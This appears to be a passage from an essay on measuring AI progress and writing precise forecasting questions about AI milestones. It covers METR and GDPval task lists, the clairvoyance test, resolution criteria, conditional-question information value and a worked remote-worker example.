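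METR has started to add tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to draw a trend line.

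Progress on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to that trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to verify. Hong found that no model met the standard for employees on real assignments at Epoch AI.

When researchers break a job into tasks, they leave out some of the work, such as deciding what the tasks are, noticing that one task has made another unnecessary, and telling the client that the plan has changed. An AI given a finished task list doesn't have to do this work. METR recognises part of the problem and requires its long tasks to be coherent units, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But even a coherent 20-hour task comes with its goal already written down.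 The surveyed AI researchers who expected machines to do every task decades before every occupation may have had this kind of missing work in mind.

A few tasks can also hold back a whole job. Suppose AI does 80% of the hours in a research project instantly and people still have to do the rest. The project finishes at most five times as fast. If the remaining part is an experiment that takes a fixed three months, the gain may be much smaller. The share of tasks AI can complete is therefore a reasonable guide to how much labour it could save, but a poor guide to when it could do the job alone, which depends on the last few tasks.

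### Selection bias in the task list

Sampling tasks removes the bias towards milestones that would make good headlines. Nobody picks tasks for a GDPval occupation for that reason, and tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines may be included. A published task list is also easier to criticise than a famous problem, because anyone can check what is missing.

But each of these lists is selective. METR needs tasks that a program can score. GDPval covers jobs that people do mostly on a computer, and gives the AI its instructions and files at the start. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client during the work. OpenAI's figures cover the work its researchers chose to give agents, and the researchers presumably keep tasks they expect agents to do badly. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder tasks, which would make progress look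 slower than it is.

These filters mostly remove the same things, namely work with other people and work whose goal is unclear at the start, so averaging the four measures wouldn't cancel the bias. If AI is worse at the missing work, as METR's judgement tasks suggest, all four make AI look closer to general capability than it is. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody has scored the missing work.

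Researchers could sample random hours from people's working days instead of tasks from a list. The sample would include meetings, misunderstandings and time spent finding out who has the right file. But they couldn't test an AI system on the same hour, because the colleagues involved would already know how it had turned out.

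## How to write milestone questions that resolve as intended

Even writers who choose tasks well have to turn them into a question. They can fix many faults of wording before anyone forecasts, but careful wording doesn't fix every fault, because a clear question can still be about the wrong thing.

### The clairvoyance test

A question passes the *clairvoyance test* if it could be settled at once by someone who can see every future event, document and measurement but can't ask what the writer meant. Decision analysts have used versions of the test for decades, and Metaculus includes it in its guidelines for question writers. One of Metaculus's examples of a failure is whether an AI will show a goal that its human creators didn't supply. This question fails because a clairvoyant could watch every AI system in the world and still not know what counts as a goal.

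Everyday verbs can also be ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still resolve on something other than the event it was meant to forecast. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched the missile, but the market resolved No because the US Department of Defense, the source named in the rules, wouldn't confirm the details they required. A clairvoyant could have predicted this outcome because the rules were clear.

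A question can also have a good source and a clear threshold and still reveal little. The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI forecasts with human ones. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters who expected AI to reach the human standard also argued that this wouldn't mean much in practice. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the two views are consistent.

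### Precision versus relevance

The events people care about most are often the hardest to define, and the easiest ones to check are often poor substitutes for them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

A precise but irrelevant question hurts either the reader or the forecasters, depending on whether the forecasters notice the problem. Gil points out that if they do, they will forecast the written criteria, and the reader gets a forecast of something other than what they wanted to know. If they don't, the reader gets a useful forecast, but the forecasters lose points or money when the question resolves. This seems to have happened to the missile traders. In the 2026 Olympiad contract, by contrast, the price after the perfect scores was mostly a forecast of an announcement.

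A somewhat vague question with a trusted judge can be better than a precise one. *Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details at the start and stating general principles, with a procedure for deciding the details later. Writers can combine the two by giving detailed rules for the cases they foresee and a sentence of intent for the rest, such as "This question is about what AI can do, whether or not anyone sells it." The sentence of intent matters more for distant dates, because events the rules don't cover have more time to occur.

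### Fixing the wording

**Capability, release, adoption and recognition.** A laboratory may build a system in March, release it in September and see businesses rely on it two years later, while an official body may never comment. A question writer interested in capability should accept credible evidence from an unreleased system, and ask about release and adoption separately. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also warns against questions that depend on someone using particular words, because people under pressure choose vague ones. The answer to "When will OpenAI say it has built AGI?", for example, depends partly on what the company's lawyers advise it to say.

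The resolution criteria should specify the required success rate and the number of attempts, cost, tools and amount of human help allowed. Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* requires a score above 1.27 on RE-Bench and allows tools and supporting software, but rules out systematic unfair advantages over the human participants. Someone must still decide which advantages are unfair, but this is much better than leaving the conditions out. A writer who can't justify a single threshold can ask about two, such as 50% and 80% success, so readers can see how much the forecast date depends on the threshold.

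Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer rather than what a particular source reports, unless the author stresses otherwise. Its checklist recommends fallback sources, and its *Question Template* has a space for a secondary source next to the primary one. A fallback source might have let the missile market resolve as intended. If people have to judge the outcome, the criteria should name the judges or say how to choose them, and should state what evidence they will see and how they will settle a tie.

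When a test is discontinued, the question writer can accept a successor of similar difficulty, ask judges whether AI would have passed the old test, or annul the question. Annulling can distort forecasts. Suppose AI would pass a test in 60 of 100 possible futures. The organisers retire the test before an official result in 20 of those 60, because AI is getting so good at it, and in only 2 of the other 40. The question then resolves in 78 futures, 40 of them with a Yes. Since annulled questions aren't scored, a forecaster who believes AI has a 60% chance of passing does best by answering 51%.

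Metaculus discourages changing a question's wording after it opens, and its template has a change log with the date, the user and a summary. Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* use software-style version numbers, in which a change that breaks compatibility gets a new leading number. This would distinguish correcting a typo from lowering a pass mark, and anyone studying the forecasts could check whether a jump in the median coincided with new rules. For a serious flaw, one of Gil's options is to close the old question early, score it under its original text and open a corrected one, which seems fairest when many people have already forecast.

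A writer can test a draft question by asking several people to use it to rule on a few invented outcomes. If one reader in ten would misread a clause, a pilot with ten readers has a 65% chance of including at least one who misreads it, and a pilot with twenty has an 88% chance. Gil notes that Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in its criteria.

### Several milestones and the link between them

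When no single milestone is good enough, a writer can ask about several. Metaculus suggests replacing the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with questions about whether it will lose first place in GDP, whether the dollar will lose its status as the main reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing indicators that correlate strongly with the target but weakly with each other. Three coding benchmarks would be a poor set because they measure nearly the same thing.

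Some projects combine the answers. CSET's *Future Indices* linked near-term forecasts to three scenarios for US-China relations and technology over the following five years. Metaculus has since introduced weighted sets of questions, and *Announcing Indexes* gives the example of an "AGI Readiness Index" with eight parts, including legislation and incident reporting. A single number is easy to follow, but it depends on someone's choice of weights.

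Conditional questions avoid the need for weights by asking how likely general AI (G) is with and without the milestone (M). The answers also show how much a milestone is worth asking about. Uncertainty about an event with probability p can be measured by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is highest when p is 50% and zero when the event is certain or impossible. The share of the uncertainty about G that a forecaster can expect the milestone to remove is

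1 − [P(M) × H(P(G|M)) + P(not M) × H(P(G|not M))] / H(P(G))

In the earlier example, the conditional probabilities are 40% if the milestone happens and 5% if it doesn't. If the milestone has a 60% chance, finding out whether it happened would remove about 16% of the uncertainty on average. If it has a 2% chance, finding out would remove about 5%, because the answer will almost certainly be No, as everybody already expects.

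### The conditional trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this kind to find better questions about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and asked each which events would substantially change their estimate of the risk. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. For each question, they considered several wordings and looked for cases where it would resolve Yes or No contrary to what they intended.

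Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute forecasting each question, and the researchers picked a smaller set for careful rating. They compared the results with those for popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A well-known bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test removed 0.27%, and a question about language models playing chess removed practically none.

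The comparison gives the new questions an advantage, because the same eight superforecasters had helped to select them, while the popular questions were chosen because many people had forecast them. One person's strong opinion could also change an average. The target matters too, since a Turing test may be only slightly informative about extinction and much more informative about general AI. Even so, the study shows that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is, at least for forecasting extinction.

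The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about which questions were useful. Among the questions for 2030, one about AI making purchases by itself ranked second with the experts and last with the superforecasters. A milestone that settles an argument for one group may therefore not settle it for another.

### What the METR pilot asked

The small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute about a threefold acceleration of AI progress shows how hard it is to define even a technical target. The researchers measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The acceleration would count as having happened if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period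 before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The definition compares very different models by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge their economic value. This arguably fails the clairvoyance test, because even someone who could see the whole future couldn't look up the verdict of a panel that never met. Although the definition was detailed, METR found signs that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently.

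The pilot's participants expected to learn little from RE-Bench, although its scores are precise and the AI Digest respondents had forecast them well. One participant expected developers to train for the test, perhaps unintentionally, without producing broader skills. By contrast, the experts thought acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Replacing researchers is both harder and more vaguely defined than scoring well on RE-Bench, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference.

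A forecaster's conditional answers must also be consistent with their overall answers. The superforecasters' median answers were 8% for acceleration overall and 18% if AI beat people at month-long research projects. Someone who gave both answers could give that milestone at most a 44% chance, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. McCaslin and colleagues built a similar check into their survey and asked people to revise answers that failed it.

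People may not change their minds in the way they predict. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results of a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and examined how their views on biological risk changed once they knew the results. Researchers could do the same for AI milestones, and compare how people expected their views to change with how they actually changed.

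### Letting a later panel decide

A panel like LEAP's can consider things the question writer didn't anticipate, such as a system that passes every test but can't remember last week's work. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgement as well as the technology. Suppose general AI has a 50% chance of existing by some date, and a majority of the panel has a 70% chance of saying it exists if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance that the question resolves Yes is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%.

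Besides asking for each forecaster's own probability, surveyors can reduce this problem by publishing examples of how today's panel would rule on invented systems.

Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, which gives forecasters feedback within days on questions that may take decades to resolve. They randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. But teams could collude or settle for an obvious guess, so the rules have to make this difficult. Both teams will also score well if they share the same mistaken belief about AI.

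### A worked example: "AI can do a remote worker's job by 2030"

This claim fails the clairvoyance test in almost every word. "AI" could mean one system or several, and "can" could refer to a laboratory demonstration or a product. "A remote worker" could be a data-entry clerk or a tax lawyer. "Job" could mean most of the tasks or all of the responsibility, and "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year. A writer could replace it with three questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2030:

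1. **Tasks.** Will one AI system acceptably complete at least 80% of 200 remote-work assignments? A named testing organisation draws them at random from recent, unpublished work in ten listed occupations. Professionals judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI did the work. The system gets one attempt, ordinary office software and no human help, and may cost no more than the employee. It doesn't have to be on sale.
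2. **Whole jobs.** Will one AI system work for three months in ten remote jobs, one from each occupation, and satisfy the managers in at least seven? The managers may give it only as much supervision as a new employee gets, and the same cost limit applies.
3. **The original claim.** In January 2031, will most of a 15-member panel agree that an AI system able to do the whole job of a typical remote worker existed by the deadline? The panel's members and voting rules are public from the start.

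Forecasters give a probability for each combination of answers to the task and job questions, and then the chance that the panel agrees in each case. With invented numbers:

| Tasks | Whole jobs | Chance of this combination | Chance that the panel agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 90% |
| Yes | No | 30% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 60% |
| No | No | 40% | 3% |

The overall chance of a Yes from the panel is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 37%. The headline figure would have been 55% if based only on the task test, and 30% if based only on the job trial. If AI passed the task test, the forecast for the original claim would rise to 60%. If it then failed the job trial, the forecast would fall to 35%.

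The new wording specifies the date, the number of systems, the cost, and whether the question is about capability or release. It still leaves reviewers to interpret "acceptably" and the panel to interpret "typical". Employers who volunteer their work may also have unusually tidy files.

A system can also pass by chance. One that can do 76% of such assignments has about an 11% chance of reaching 80% on a random 200. If ten companies entered such systems and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 68% of the time. The rules should therefore require a system to pass again on fresh assignments.

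The biggest remaining risk is that nobody runs the tests. A No could then mean either that AI failed or that nobody tested it, and annulling the question instead could bias the forecasts. The best remedy is to fund and schedule both tests before anyone forecasts, with a second organisation ready to take over, although this costs far more than writing a paragraph of criteria.

### Objections

Many people won't read criteria this long. Metaculus advises writers to put minor details in the fine print and remove any complication that doesn't make the question more insightful. Careful readers have an advantage on a scored platform, but survey respondents may gain nothing from reading closely. METR (2026) ran a survey about the use of AI tools and considered the method's most severe problem to be that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Before asking for forecasts,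 surveyors could ask respondents to decide whether one invented case meets the criteria, which would at least identify those who had misunderstood.

Sets of questions also take a lot of time to answer. McCaslin and colleagues told superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, or more than four hours in all, and gave busy experts only three or six. The number of possible combinations of outcomes also grows quickly, from four for two yes-or-no milestones, as in the table, to 1,024 for ten. On a volunteer platform, Gil warns, extra questions can spread forecasters' attention too thinly. Two or three distinct milestones are probably better than a dozen overlapping ones.

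A harder objection is that some concepts have no satisfactory operational form, and general AI may be one. People who agree on a milestone can also still disagree about what would follow. In the METR pilot, superforecasters gave every extreme social outcome in the survey, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought such an acceleration implied general AI, while the superforecasters were split.
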